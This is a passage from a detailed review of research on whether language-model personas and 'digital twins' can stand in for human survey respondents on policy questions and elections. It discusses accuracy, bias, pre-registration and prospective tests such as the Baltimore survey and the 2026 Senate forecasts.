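Researchers who lack detailed records sometimes ask a language model to invent the missing details. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested four levels of invention with six open models and about a million personas. Personas at the first level contained only facts sampled from US census data, such as age, sex, race and state. At the second level, a model added income, education and occupation from fixed lists. At the third, it added subjective details such as political affiliation and leisure interests, and at the fourth, it wrote a free description of the person.

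The more of each persona the model wrote, the further the simulated presidential votes moved from the real results, nearly always to the left. In a run with Llama 3.1 70B, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election when the model invented the most persona detail. The votes also drifted for 2016 and 2020, even though those results were probably in the models' training data.

Part of the explanation may be that a model inventing party affiliations makes too many people Democrats, which would largely determine the result of the simulated election. The tone of the descriptions may also matter. Li and colleagues found that the longer descriptions were more positive, full of words such as "love", "proud" and "community", with little about hardship.

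The same drift appeared outside elections. Personas with more invented content were more likely to choose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and to value the humanities over science and engineering. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they could show that the personas' opinions changed but could not measure how accurate they were. Such personas could still mislead a regulator trying to gauge support for emissions rules. These findings concern details that a model makes up, and may not hold for details collected from real people.

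### Stability and accuracy

Jahn, Klinke and colleagues tested how much it would help to use a method that gives the same result every time. Their discussion paper is summarised in *Consistently Wrong*, a post on a German research network's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). They ran the same 123-variable survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with a new human sample each time, and generated 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini.

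How often results held up from one wave to another depended on how the simulation produced respondents. The average rate was 0.59 when the model generated a whole batch from one prompt, 0.75 when respondents were built one after another, and 0.86 when a varied set of personas was created first and then expanded into a larger sample. The rate for the human samples was 0.87.

Agreement with the human answers improved much less, and its average stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated conditions. A model that gives the same wrong answer every week is perfectly stable, so repeating a simulation cannot reveal an error that occurs in every run. Product surveys differ from policy surveys, but this reasoning applies to both. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly reproducible, while relationships between variables were much less so.

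### What pre-registration can fix

Simulated respondents cost Lam and colleagues a cent or less each, so a team can try hundreds of configurations and publish only the one that worked, without telling readers about the rest. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested language models in 2,430 configurations for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the configuration, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. A researcher could even drop the models that disagreed without saying so, then report three that agreed as a robustness check.

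Pre-registration is the usual remedy, but the word covers three different commitments.

| What researchers register | Picking the best of many runs | Choosing the measure afterwards | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analysis of new human data | Still possible | Prevented if the plan names the score | Still possible for questions asked before |
| The simulation set-up | Prevented if they have not already compared runs with the human answers | Prevented if the plan names the score | Still possible |
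| The predictions themselves | Prevented if they name one main set | Still possible | Prevented for the new results, but not for older results on the same question |

Researchers who preregister the analysis of a human survey can also register how they will score the simulation. This prevents them from switching from individual accuracy to toplines because the toplines look better, which is valuable given how little Cummins's measures agreed. But they can still run the simulation many times against the finished survey data and report the best result.

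To prevent that, researchers have to register the simulation too. Vaccaro proposes a template that records the exact model version, the settings, the full text of the prompt, the treatment of refusals, the measure, and how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, adds a plan for handling multiple comparisons and warns against treating answers from one model as independent observations. If researchers treated them as independent, they could make almost any difference statistically significant by simulating more people.

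Pre-registration is a weaker safeguard if the human data already exist. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that it normally works because the data do not exist when researchers commit to a procedure, but anyone can secretly run an available model first. They therefore propose registering the whole procedure for the next suitable model to be released, which in their data would have meant an average wait of about two weeks.

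They tested this proposal on two classification tasks with known answers, not on simulated surveys. In one, models judged which of two days' food diaries contained fewer calories. The later day did about half the time, and a configuration counted as misleading if it picked that day in at least 53 percent of cases. In 32 of 44 instances, a misleading configuration stopped being misleading on the next model. But 100 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than 53 heads about 69 percent of the time, so chance alone could account for most of that success rate. The proposal may still work, since a fresh test should expose a lucky result, but the experiment is weak evidence that the new model itself makes the difference.

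Registering predictions before the survey results are available protects against memorisation and prevents researchers from picking the run that best matches those results. It protects less well when questions are repeated from earlier surveys, as some were in the Baltimore study.

When Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research for *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, the models' ratings matched people's less closely, though the size of the drop varied between models. According to Cummins, people adjusted their ratings to the new meaning, while the models tended to give nearly the same ratings as before. One would expect this if the models were relying on familiar text.

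A team that registers one model, one prompt and one temperature learns only about that combination, even if it follows the plan exactly. Vaccaro accepts this objection and suggests registering a set of configurations, with a rule for combining their results. Peng and colleagues, for example, compared other models and temperatures alongside their 19 studies.

Researchers with enough human data can also choose a configuration on one half and test it on the other. When Cummins tried this on the election survey, the chosen configuration scored 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. The approach failed with the 85 people, where the configuration that almost perfectly matched the correlation between scales in one half gave −0.02 in the other, when the true correlation was 0.36.

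A company may also withdraw the registered version of a model before anyone can repeat the study, or change how it behaves without changing its name. Vaccaro recommends keeping complete records of the model's inputs and outputs. These let others check the original analysis, but nobody can ask a withdrawn model a new question. A pollster who has validated one version has to test its successor too, and cannot assume it will do better, because Cummins found no general advantage for newer models over older ones.

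## Pre-registered studies on new questions, including regulation and fairness

From April to June 2025, Peng and colleagues, social scientists mostly at Columbia University, ran 19 pre-registered studies and put the same questions to a digital twin of every participant. Some studies reused well-known questions and experiments, while others were new, so no model could have memorised their results before they were run. One study asked Americans whether hidden fees are fair and whether the government should regulate them. *Science Advances* has since published the project, according to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026).

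The participants came from a panel of just over 2,000 Americans who had each spent about two and a half hours on the questionnaire used to build the twins. Of these, 1,784 took part in at least one study. Most took part in several, so the 19 samples add up to 13,506. The studies recorded 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a news article or apply for a job. When an experiment randomly assigned a person to one version of a question, that person's twin got the same version.

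### What the personal data added

Peng and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 the questions with each participant's full record, with only the 14 demographic variables, and with no personal information. They also scored answers generated at random, without a model. The table shows averages across the outcomes.

| Information about the person | Individual-level accuracy | Correlation across respondents |
|---|---|---|
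| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic variables | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None (empty persona) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record was 0.002 more accurate than the demographic persona, a difference well within chance. The demographic persona was 0.012 more accurate than the empty persona. About 90 percent of the demographic persona's lead over random answers therefore came from the model's default answers, which is similar to what Taday Morocho and colleagues found with the World Values Survey.

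The correlations differ more, though all are low. A correlation of 0.2 is about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence. The empty persona's correlation is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers changed with the wording. Some of the demographic persona's 0.145 may also come from these differences in wording.

### Better ordering without better answers

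Peng and colleagues use an example to explain how the extra data raised the correlation by about a third without changing accuracy. Two people with similar demographics rate how much they feel a lack of control on a scale from 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, which is one point off each time. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which is also one point off each time but in the right order. On the real question about lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 and accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

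There is also an arithmetical reason. If predictions have a correlation of r with people's answers, then even after the best possible linear rescaling their typical error is

> typical error = human standard deviation × √(1 − r²)

The typical error is 0.989 standard deviations when r is 0.145 and 0.980 when r is 0.197, so better ordering of this size can reduce it by only about 1 percent. An accuracy of 0.746 means an average error of 0.254, and 1 percent of that is between 0.002 and 0.003, close to the gain in the table. Correlations would have to be far higher to make individual answers much easier to guess.

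The personal data also changed the answers less than one might expect. The full twins answered more like the demographic personas than like the real people. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed on average by 0.132 from those of the demographic personas, 0.175 from those of the empty persona and 0.252 from those of the real people.

Some of the weakness comes from the data, not the language model. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on some participants' answers to a question and used it to predict everyone else's. Even with the full records of 650 people as training data, the correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29. Scores on the questionnaire's personality scales and reasoning tests are rather weak predictors of how a person will answer an unrelated question.

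The same comparison contains the most favorable result for demographic personas. When both models had only the 14 demographic variables, the language model ranked people about as well as the statistical model trained on roughly 225 people's answers, even though the language model was given no human answers to the question. On individual-level accuracy, the language model only matched a statistical model trained on about 75 people.

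### An average worth about ten people

For a topline, individual errors matter less than the average. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 human standard deviations across the outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant on 105 of the 164, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. Peng and colleagues translate this into a sample size. The average of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, so

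> twins: (0.352σ)² ≈ 0.12σ²
>
> ten people: σ²/10 = 0.10σ²

By this calculation, the average of hundreds of twins is about as informative as a survey of ten people. Ten is a slight overestimate. Solving for n gives eight, and the true figure is lower still because squaring the average gap understates the average of the squared gaps. A yes-or-no poll of ten people has a margin of error of about 31 points.

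Interviewing more people reduces a sample's error, but adding more twins does not reduce the simulation's. The estimate also averages over very mixed results. On some questions, including the fairness of fees, the twins came much closer than ten people would.

### Hidden fees

The fees study covered charges that companies add to an advertised price, such as a hotel's resort fee or a food delivery app's service fee. The Biden administration called the worst of them "junk fees", and regulators from both parties have pressed for limits on them. Peng and colleagues asked 400 people about 19 fees in seven industries. Each person assessed one fee from each of six industries. Participants first tried to pick the correct definition of the fee from four options. After seeing the correct answer, they rated the fee's fairness from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

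People chose the right definition 52 percent of the time, while twins did so 99.9 percent of the time. The prompt had told the model to allow for human limits and uncertainty, evidently with little effect. Yet the average fairness ratings were almost identical, at 3.28 for people and 3.27 for twins. The survey design probably helped, because it closed the gap in knowledge by telling people what each fee was for before they rated it. An ordinary poll would have collected many ratings from people who misunderstood the fee.

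The table lists the fees from the least to the most fair in people's eyes.

| Fee | People | Twins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restocking fee for using a hotel mini-fridge | 2.29 | 2.23 | −0.06 |
| Frequent traveller surcharge, car rental | 2.43 | 2.67 | +0.24 |
| Ticket delivery fee | 2.56 | 3.61 | +1.05 |
| Regulatory response fee, food delivery app | 2.69 | 2.59 | −0.10 |
| Hotel destination fee | 2.93 | 3.12 | +0.19 |
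| Hotel resort fee | 3.04 | 2.95 | −0.09 |
| Ticket order processing fee | 3.05 | 3.48 | +0.43 |
| Apartment move-in fee | 3.10 | 3.58 | +0.48 |
| Hospital facility fee | 3.28 | 2.81 | −0.47 |
| Concession recovery fee, car rental | 3.29 | 3.34 | +0.05 |
| Facility charge on event tickets | 3.36 | 3.51 | +0.15 |
| Vehicle licensing fee, car rental | 3.44 | 3.71 | +0.27 |
| Credit card balance transfer fee | 3.56 | 3.63 | +0.07 |
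| Express fee, food delivery app | 3.64 | 3.00 | −0.64 |
| Valet trash fee, apartment | 3.66 | 3.36 | −0.30 |
| Apartment amenity fee | 3.70 | 3.55 | −0.15 |
| Service fee, food delivery app | 3.91 | 3.86 | −0.05 |
| Toll transponder fee, car rental | 4.15 | 3.27 | −0.88 |
| Credit card foreign transaction fee | 4.30 | 3.86 | −0.44 |

Although the ratings match overall, the twins rated some fees as fairer than people did and others as less fair. The typical gap on a single fee is 0.32 points, and seven of the 19 gaps are statistically significant. The two sets of ratings correlate at about 0.64 across the fees, so the twins gave a reasonable idea of which fees people resent, but the exceptions would matter to a regulator deciding where to start. People rated the ticket delivery fee as the third least fair, perhaps because sellers charge it even for electronic tickets, while the twins rated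 it as the fifth fairest.

The twins also agreed with one another far more than people did. The standard deviation of their average ratings was 0.62, half the human figure of 1.24.

### Support for regulating fees

At the end of the survey, participants said whether the government should regulate pricing practices, and how likely they would be to support a ban on separating mandatory fees from the base price. Peng and colleagues averaged the two answers into one score from 1 to 7 and fitted this equation to people and twins together:

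> support = constant − 0.44 × ideology + 0.44 × twin − 0.53 × ideology × twin

Ideology is measured on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, centered on the sample average, and "twin" is 1 for a twin and 0 for a person. At average ideology, twins supported regulation 0.44 points more than people did. Because each twin had the same ideology as its human, this is also the difference between the two groups' average support. On fairness, the difference was 0.01 points.

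The last term shows that ideology mattered much more among the twins. Each step to the right lowered support by 0.44 points among people and by 0.97 among twins. The equation puts very liberal and very conservative respondents 1.8 points apart among people and 3.9 points apart among twins, on a scale with a 6-point range. Twins overstated support by 0.97 points at one step to the left of the average ideology, matched it almost exactly at one step to the right, and understated it by 0.62 points at two steps to the right.

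Shor and colleagues found a similar exaggeration of party differences on older policy questions, but many of those errors cancelled out in the overall results. In this study they cancelled only in part, because the twins overestimated support on the left by more than they underestimated it on the right. A consumer agency that relied on the simulation would have expected more public support for a rule than there was, and a much larger ideological divide over it.

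Averaging partly explains why one survey could succeed on fairness and fail on regulation. The fairness score pools 19 fees, so a rating that is too high for ticket delivery offsets one that is too low for toll transponders. The regulation score pools only two questions, which people tend to answer alike, so errors have little room to cancel.

The two subjects also differ in how political they are. Conservatives have no well-known position on toll transponders, so the persona gives the model little to exaggerate, and its default answer that most fees are somewhat unfair happens to match the public's view. Regulation is a standard issue dividing left and right, and the model exaggerated that divide. Real people can also resent a resort fee without wanting the government to ban it.

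A second fairness study, on advertising, had results much like those for the fee ratings. Peng and colleagues told 357 people about a snack that suits women's tastes, and said that the company would advertise it either to everyone or only to women. On a scale from 1 to 9, people rated the broad campaign 7.47 for fairness and the targeted one 6.38. The twins' averages were 7.30 and 6.50, after correcting the order, which the paper seems to have reversed, judging by its description of the result. But 63 percent of twins answered 7, compared with 20 percent of people, and the correlation between people and their twins was only 0.13. The twins therefore showed that people prefer broad advertising, but very little about which people object to targeting.

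### Taxes, hiring and online advertising

Three more of the studies concern policy. In the first, Peng and colleagues gave about 1,160 people questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of American attitudes. On a scale from 1 to 5, willingness to pay higher taxes for better health care for everyone averaged 3.27 among people and 3.61 among twins. Across respondents, people's answers to this question correlated with their twins' at 0.61, about three times the project's average, although correlations were generally lower on political questions than on other subjects.

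Ideology predicts views on taxes and welfare well, which probably explains the strong correlation. It may also explain why the twins' answers varied more than people's, with a standard deviation of 1.53 against 1.36. Simulated answers usually vary too little, but this exception fits the fees study, since in both cases the model moves respondents towards the ends of the scale where ideology is relevant. These questions are also among the most familiar in American social science, so the result is weaker evidence of how a twin would respond to a new tax proposal.

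In the second study, on hiring, 999 people saw four job advertisements, two from firms that screened applicants with an algorithm and two from firms that used human screeners. People rated the firms with algorithms worse on all eight questions. Their agreement that the hiring policy was fair and unbiased was 0.30 points lower for these firms on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.04 points lower among the twins. People also expected less social contact at these firms, by 0.59 points, compared with 0.09 for the twins.

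Peng and colleagues note that the twins recovered the algorithm's true effect on some questions, such as whether people would apply for the job. But the twins' reaction was between −0.03 and −0.09 on every question, so it was close to the human reaction only where people also reacted very little.

In the third study, about 1,200 people each rated how much one of six online advertising practices violated their privacy, with 1 meaning "not at all". Two of the practices use newer technology that keeps browsing data on the user's device and targets either a group of users or the individual.

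| Practice | People | Twins | Correlation across respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advertisements and no tracking | 1.74 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Advertisements without targeting | 2.13 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Advertisements matched to the current page | 2.66 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Group targeting, data stay on the device | 4.67 | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Individual targeting, data stay on the device | 4.46 | 2.82 | −0.07 |
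| Tracking across websites | 5.47 | 4.60 | 0.09 |

The twins' average ratings put the six practices in nearly the same order as people's did, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but did not help identify which people minded. The twins also overstated the most policy-relevant difference. Moving from tracking across websites to group targeting with data on the device lowered the perceived violation by 0.8 points among people and by 1.9 among twins. A regulator relying on the twins might have concluded that the new technology resolves most of the public's objections, when most of them remain.

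### Whether the twins favour both regulation and technology

Peng and colleagues conclude that their twins were both "pro-human" and "pro-technology". The "pro-human" label covers trust in other people, support for regulating fees and support for health care taxes. The individual results are real, but this general description goes somewhat beyond them.

Among the questions on regulation and public spending, the results for fees and health care both fit the direction the researchers describe, but those for a third question do not. It asked whether the government should do everything it can to raise the living standards of poor Americans or people should take care of themselves. Twins were slightly less favourable to government action than people were, scoring 3.44 against 3.55 on a five-point scale. The twins may lean towards particular causes that few texts argue against, such as transparent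 prices and better health care, rather than towards a larger role for government.

The evidence on technology is weaker. In the hiring study, the twins distinguished less than people did between algorithms and human screeners, but they did not think more highly of algorithmic hiring. The published figures imply that they rated the fairness of firms using algorithms at about 4.6, slightly below people's 4.7. In another of the 19 studies, on imagined situations such as a late teammate, twins also reacted less than people to changes in the description. Their weaker reaction to algorithms may be part of the same pattern.

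The privacy results are better evidence, but people and twins differed by 0.74 points even when there was no technology to approve of. People who were not tracked or shown any advertisement still reported an average violation of 1.74, while every twin gave the literally correct answer, 1.

Two other studies fit the description badly. Twins wanted nearly five different controls over TikTok's recommendations, while people wanted two. Peng and colleagues read this as a belief in technology under human control, but it could equally be wariness. In the other study, a digital certificate of authenticity raised the value that people placed on a luxury product but had no effect on the twins' valuations.

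The two leanings come from the exploratory analysis, and the researchers illustrate them with selected examples. For a stricter test, they would decide in advance which answer to each question favours regulation or technology, then count the answers to every question.

DAPLab, a Columbia research group that includes several of the same people, describes a related "blue-shift", in which more detailed personas give more progressive answers. Li and colleagues found a similar drift, which came from details invented by a model rather than collected from real people.

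### Familiar experiments

Two studies of default options show how published research can influence language models' answers. A default is what happens if a person makes no choice, and governments use defaults to raise take-up of pensions or green electricity. Peng and colleagues found that people were more likely to end up with a green energy plan when it was the default, but the digital twins were not. For organ donation, the default had no effect on the participants but a strong effect on the twins, like the one found in a famous experiment published in 2003.

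The twins reproduced the published result where a well-known study existed, but the participants responded differently. The model's training data very likely included descriptions of the old experiment. A policy team testing a default rule could not have told whether the twins' answers reflected the published result or how people would actually respond.

Human judgment did better on a small set of comparable tasks. The researchers asked 68 people, mostly academics, managers and students, to predict five of the project's experimental effects, including that of the green energy default, from a short description and the control group's average. Their average prediction of the effect on people was statistically compatible with the actual effect in all five cases.

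### Demographic personas and newer models

The results for fees, taxes, hiring and advertising all come from full twins. For the demographic personas, Peng and colleagues report average scores over all the outcomes and the one example about feeling a lack of control, but no separate figures for the fees study. The published results therefore don't show how well a purely demographic persona predicts support for fee regulation. The data and code are public, so another team could calculate it.

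A reasonable guess is that demographic personas would show the same exaggerated effect of ideology on regulation as the full twins. They include party and ideology, and the full twins' answers were closer to theirs than to anything else. Without those two variables the effect should shrink, but the model would have little else to distinguish respondents by.

Changing the model did not help much. Peng and colleagues repeated the full-twin tests with GPT-5, DeepSeek, two versions of Gemini and a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's earlier answers. None was significantly better than the original, although several were stronger general-purpose models. Lowering the temperature to 0 helped a little, raising the correlation to 0.232 and accuracy to 0.752. Centaur, a model trained by other researchers on 10 million choices from psychology experiments, did worse than GPT-4.1. The newest model tested,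 Gemini 3 Pro, is no longer current, so newer models might do better.

### Interviews and the two kinds of correlation

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) reports much better results for simulated respondents built from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people. The simulated respondents predicted participants' General Social Survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers when asked again. Supporters of this approach can object that the Columbia twins were built from the wrong data. An interview lets people explain what they care about and why, whereas a personality questionnaire has little to do with resort fees. The statistical model's low ceiling gives this objection some support.

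Peng and colleagues respond that outsiders cannot check the interview results, because the data are not public. If the interviews touched on the subjects of the test questions, the model only had to repeat what people had said. The General Social Survey is also old and widely discussed, so the model may have learned about it in training.

The two projects' accuracy results differ less than the headlines suggest. In the earlier test of the Columbia twins, relative accuracy was 88 percent, higher than that of the interviews, and the twins' raw accuracy was no lower in the 19 new studies. The verdict changed because the twins were compared with simpler methods and, most importantly, because using 14 demographic facts worked equally well.

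The gap in correlation is much wider, but the two studies calculated it differently. Park and colleagues correlated human and simulated answers across questions, separately for each person, while Peng and colleagues correlated them across people, separately for each question. Correlations across questions are usually much higher. In the privacy study, for example, the rank correlation was 0.88 across the six practices' averages, but there was almost no correlation across people.

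Peng and colleagues argue that social scientists more often want the correlation across people, since they ask who will vote for a candidate or buy a product. This is clearly true for a campaign, but a ministry choosing among several proposals would benefit more from a high correlation across questions. That correlation is weak evidence that personas work, however, because a model could achieve most of it without any personal information.

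HugAgent, a later project from MIT and other institutions, used interviews with 54 people to predict their views on new policy questions about universal health care, public surveillance and denser housing. According to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), the best model inferred people's current beliefs correctly 78 percent of the time. When the researchers changed the circumstances and asked how each person would respond, the best result was 69 percent. People repeated their own answers 86 percent of the time after two weeks. Dividing 69 by 86 gives a relative accuracy of 80 percent, not far below Park and colleagues' figure.

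The interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new scenarios from 40 to 63 percent. Longer interviews did not reliably raise accuracy further, and one model's accuracy fell from 62 to 59 percent as the interviews got longer. On health care, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a new circumstance would change someone's view only 49 percent of the time. When it predicted a change, it got the direction right 89 percent of the time.

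## Predictions registered before people answer

Even a newly written question may resemble one that a pollster asked years ago. In a prospective test, researchers record the model's predictions before anyone has answered, so the model cannot be recalling the results. Like a human forecaster, it can still draw on older polls about related subjects.

Such tests are rare, partly because researchers have to run the simulation in the short period between finalizing a questionnaire and sending it out. In a recent psychology study described in 台灣產經新聞網's *研究發現 ChatGPT 能在受試者參加前 預測人格測試結果* (2026), GPT-4 wrote two personality questionnaires and predicted the average answers before 600 adults filled them in. The predictions were close, but statements such as "I trust others easily" are very different from questions about policy.

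### The Baltimore Area Survey

Bafna and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University ran a prospective test on the Baltimore survey. On July 8, 2026, they registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions, 21 of which were not in the previous year's wave. Then 1,161 residents answered the questions, and the researchers published the comparison in November.

The researchers based each of the 1,271 simulated respondents on a 2025 participant's demographic details and 258 earlier answers. The 2026 wave recruited a new sample, so they could not check whether each simulated respondent answered as the real resident would have. Instead, they tested whether the model ranked the questions in the right order. Such a ranking can help questionnaire designers with limited space leave out questions that nearly everyone will answer the same way.

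For each question, the researchers registered predictions of the mean answer, the variance and the differences between several pairs of groups. They calculated rank correlations between the predictions and the human results across the questions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. To estimate how high these correlations could go, they split the human respondents into random halves 1,000 times and compared the order of the questions between the halves.

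| Questions ranked by | Simulation and all respondents | Simulation and half the respondents | One half and the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| City versus county | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Black versus White | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Full-time employed versus unemployed | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Conservative versus liberal | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

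The simulation met four of the six thresholds set in advance, missing those for variance and ideology. It predicted the differences between the city and the county in half of the human sample almost as well as the other half did. The same was true for differences by employment, but that benchmark was easy to match because only 51 unemployed people took part, which makes their average answers very uncertain.

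Bafna and colleagues treat the last column as a ceiling, but a good prediction can exceed it. Both halves of the human sample contain sampling error, while a prediction contains none. The paper's appendix gives a correction. If the two halves correlate at r, a perfect prediction would correlate with the full sample at roughly

> highest possible correlation = √(2r / (1 + r))

This gives 0.84 for employment, well above the simulation's 0.57. For ideology it gives 0.72, so noise in the human data does not fully explain a correlation of 0.08.

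The main results also use predictions that differ slightly from the registered ones. The original code had discarded valid simulated answers to four questions, so the researchers recalculated the predictions from the stored answers, without using any human data from 2026. With the registered predictions, the correlation is 0.62 for means, 0.43 for employment and 0.36 for ideology. Employment then misses its threshold, leaving three successful tests instead of four. The correction seems legitimate, but registration is meant to rule out changes like this, so the registered predictions are the stricter test.

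Memorisation of earlier waves does not seem to explain the successes. Without the ten questions that had appeared in 2024, the correlation rose to 0.80 for means and 0.92 for city and county, but fell to 0.58 for race. These estimates are imprecise because there are few questions. Even with all 22, the 95 percent interval for means runs from 0.34 to 0.90.

It is less clear that the personas were responsible. As a baseline, Bafna and colleagues predicted each new question's mean from the 2025 question with the most similar wording, which gave a correlation of only 0.22. But this method matched questions about walking and cycling with one about religious attendance, so it was easy to beat. The study does not include the harder comparison of asking GPT-4.1 directly for the average answer in Baltimore, without personas.

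### A useful ranking with the wrong level

The new question closest to national policy was about fear of deportation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated mean was 0.02, the lowest of all 22 questions. The residents' mean was 0.16, the third lowest. The simulation correctly predicted that most answers would fall near the bottom of the scale, and a questionnaire designer could have used this to change the answer options so that they separated people better. But the residents' mean was about eight times the simulated one, so anyone who took the simulated figure literally would have wrongly concluded that almost nobody in the area feared deportation.

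The simulation also mispredicted how fear differed between groups. It predicted almost no difference between conservatives and liberals, but conservatives' answers were 0.25 standard deviations lower. It predicted that Black residents' answers would be slightly lower than White residents', but they were slightly higher.

Most of the other means were closer. The median error was 0.06, and 14 of the 22 questions were within 0.10. But on 20 questions, the distribution of simulated answers was statistically distinguishable from the human one. The simulated answers tended to cluster on one or two options. For example, "a few times a week" made up 85 percent of the simulated answers about walking, compared with 16 percent of the residents' answers. GPT-4.1 ranked the variances somewhat better after the researchers fine-tuned it on about 100 people's answers from an earlier wave, with correlations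 of 0.43 and 0.44.

The model's predictions of the sizes of group differences were also unreliable. When the researchers ignored the direction of each difference and ranked the questions only by its size, the correlation fell to 0.48 for city and county and to about zero for race, ideology and employment. The model mostly predicted which group would answer higher, but not which questions would show large gaps. Averaged over the published figures, the predicted gap between full-time workers and the unemployed was 0.72 standard deviations, and the actual gap was 0.32. The model also predicted that Black residents would worry more than White residents about affording to stay in their neighbourhood, by 0.62 standard deviations, but the survey found a gap of only 0.08 in the same direction.

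### How far the Baltimore results reach

Most of the 22 questions were about everyday local matters such as open windows, buses and neighbourhood shops. Conservatives and liberals differed on them by only 0.15 standard deviations on average, so there was little difference for the model to rank. The failure on ideology is therefore weak evidence about national policy, where the gaps are larger and models in other studies have exaggerated them. The successes may not carry over to national policy either, because the model ranked the nine questions that the researchers classed as behaviour and experience better (a correlation of 0.85) than the 13 they classed as attitudes and perceptions (0.63).

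The Baltimore personas were also unusually detailed. Peng and colleagues found that hundreds of earlier answers added little, but most of those answers came from personality scales and tests of reasoning. The earlier answers in Baltimore covered subjects much closer to the new questions, such as drug use in the neighbourhood and satisfaction with the police, which probably helped the model tell city residents from county residents. A campaign that knows only voters' age, race and party should not expect the same results.

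Sometimes the extra information misled the model. The one question repeated from 2025 asked whether people had opened their windows in the past 24 hours, and every simulated respondent gave the earlier answer again. The model therefore predicted that 64 percent would say yes, but 37.5 percent of residents did in 2026. The model also overestimated how much residents knew about the city. It predicted that only 4 percent would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with 56 percent of real residents. This matters for policy questions because many people have never heard of the proposal they are asked about.

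### The 2026 midterm elections

Elections allow a stricter test because a forecast can be compared with the official vote count instead of another survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 competitive races. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in simulations doing badly, and it built the simulation it tested.

Verasight drew 1,000 personas for each state from a detailed breakdown of the population, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6-sol estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. The personas therefore already contained much of the difference between one state's voters and another's. The firm froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

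| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the margin (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The firm calculated the typical error as the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error and gives large misses more weight. The margin is the gap between the two main candidates, so an error of 8.3 points on the margin is about 4 points on each candidate's share. The results were preliminary returns from two days after the election.

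Part of each typical error comes from a lean shared by all the races. Removing it shows how well each method distinguished one race from another:

> remaining error = √(typical error² − lean²)

This leaves 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls, so the simulation did worse largely because it leaned more Republican. That lean may come from anchoring the personas to 2024, a much better year for Republicans. But the polls also leaned Republican, so something else must have contributed, such as a late shift towards the Democrats or a flaw in the polls. There were only 14 races, and the two methods differed by one correct winner, so the result is better evidence that the simulation didn't improve on the polls than that it was much worse.

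Human polls also vary widely in quality. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared the final polls of five organisations in six toss-up Senate races. Their average errors on the margin ranged from 2.10 points for the *New York Times* and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, and every miss of more than 5 points underestimated the Democrats. These figures use simple averages and fewer races, so they are not directly comparable with Verasight's.

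Verasight's simulation usually got the direction of differences between groups of voters right, and it had a correlation of 0.79 with a large poll of voters. But it understated the differences, whereas the twins in Peng and colleagues' fees study overstated the ideological divide. Asking for probabilities may have helped prevent exaggeration, since a persona with a 70 percent chance of voting Republican no longer counts as a certain Republican vote. The errors were largest for young people, independents and those who had not voted in 2024, whose party loyalties give the model the least information.

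Only a dated public copy of the frozen forecasts would show that Verasight did not make several sets and choose the best one afterwards. The firm also generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study before that survey's results were available. Those answers could eventually be used to test predictions of attitudes more directly than the Senate races do.

*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) simulated a poll for the House elections. The researchers gave their personas life stories, memories of major events and, in some cases, news, then led the model step by step through whether to vote and for whom. They fixed less in advance than Verasight did. The simulation covered one week of the campaign, but the published comparison is with the polling average rather than the vote count. Those polls already existed, and campaign news often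 reports polls, so the comparison cannot fully rule out that some personas were given the polling results.

Even so, the simulated Democratic margin was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Jonaitis and colleagues point out that adding detail to the purely demographic personas moved the estimate in the right direction. But it overshot by 10 points, so it improved the estimate only if the demographic personas had put the Republicans ahead. If the House polls also understated the Democrats, the true error would be smaller. The lean was the opposite of Verasight's, so a user can't apply the same correction to every simulated poll.

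### Predicting the effect of a message

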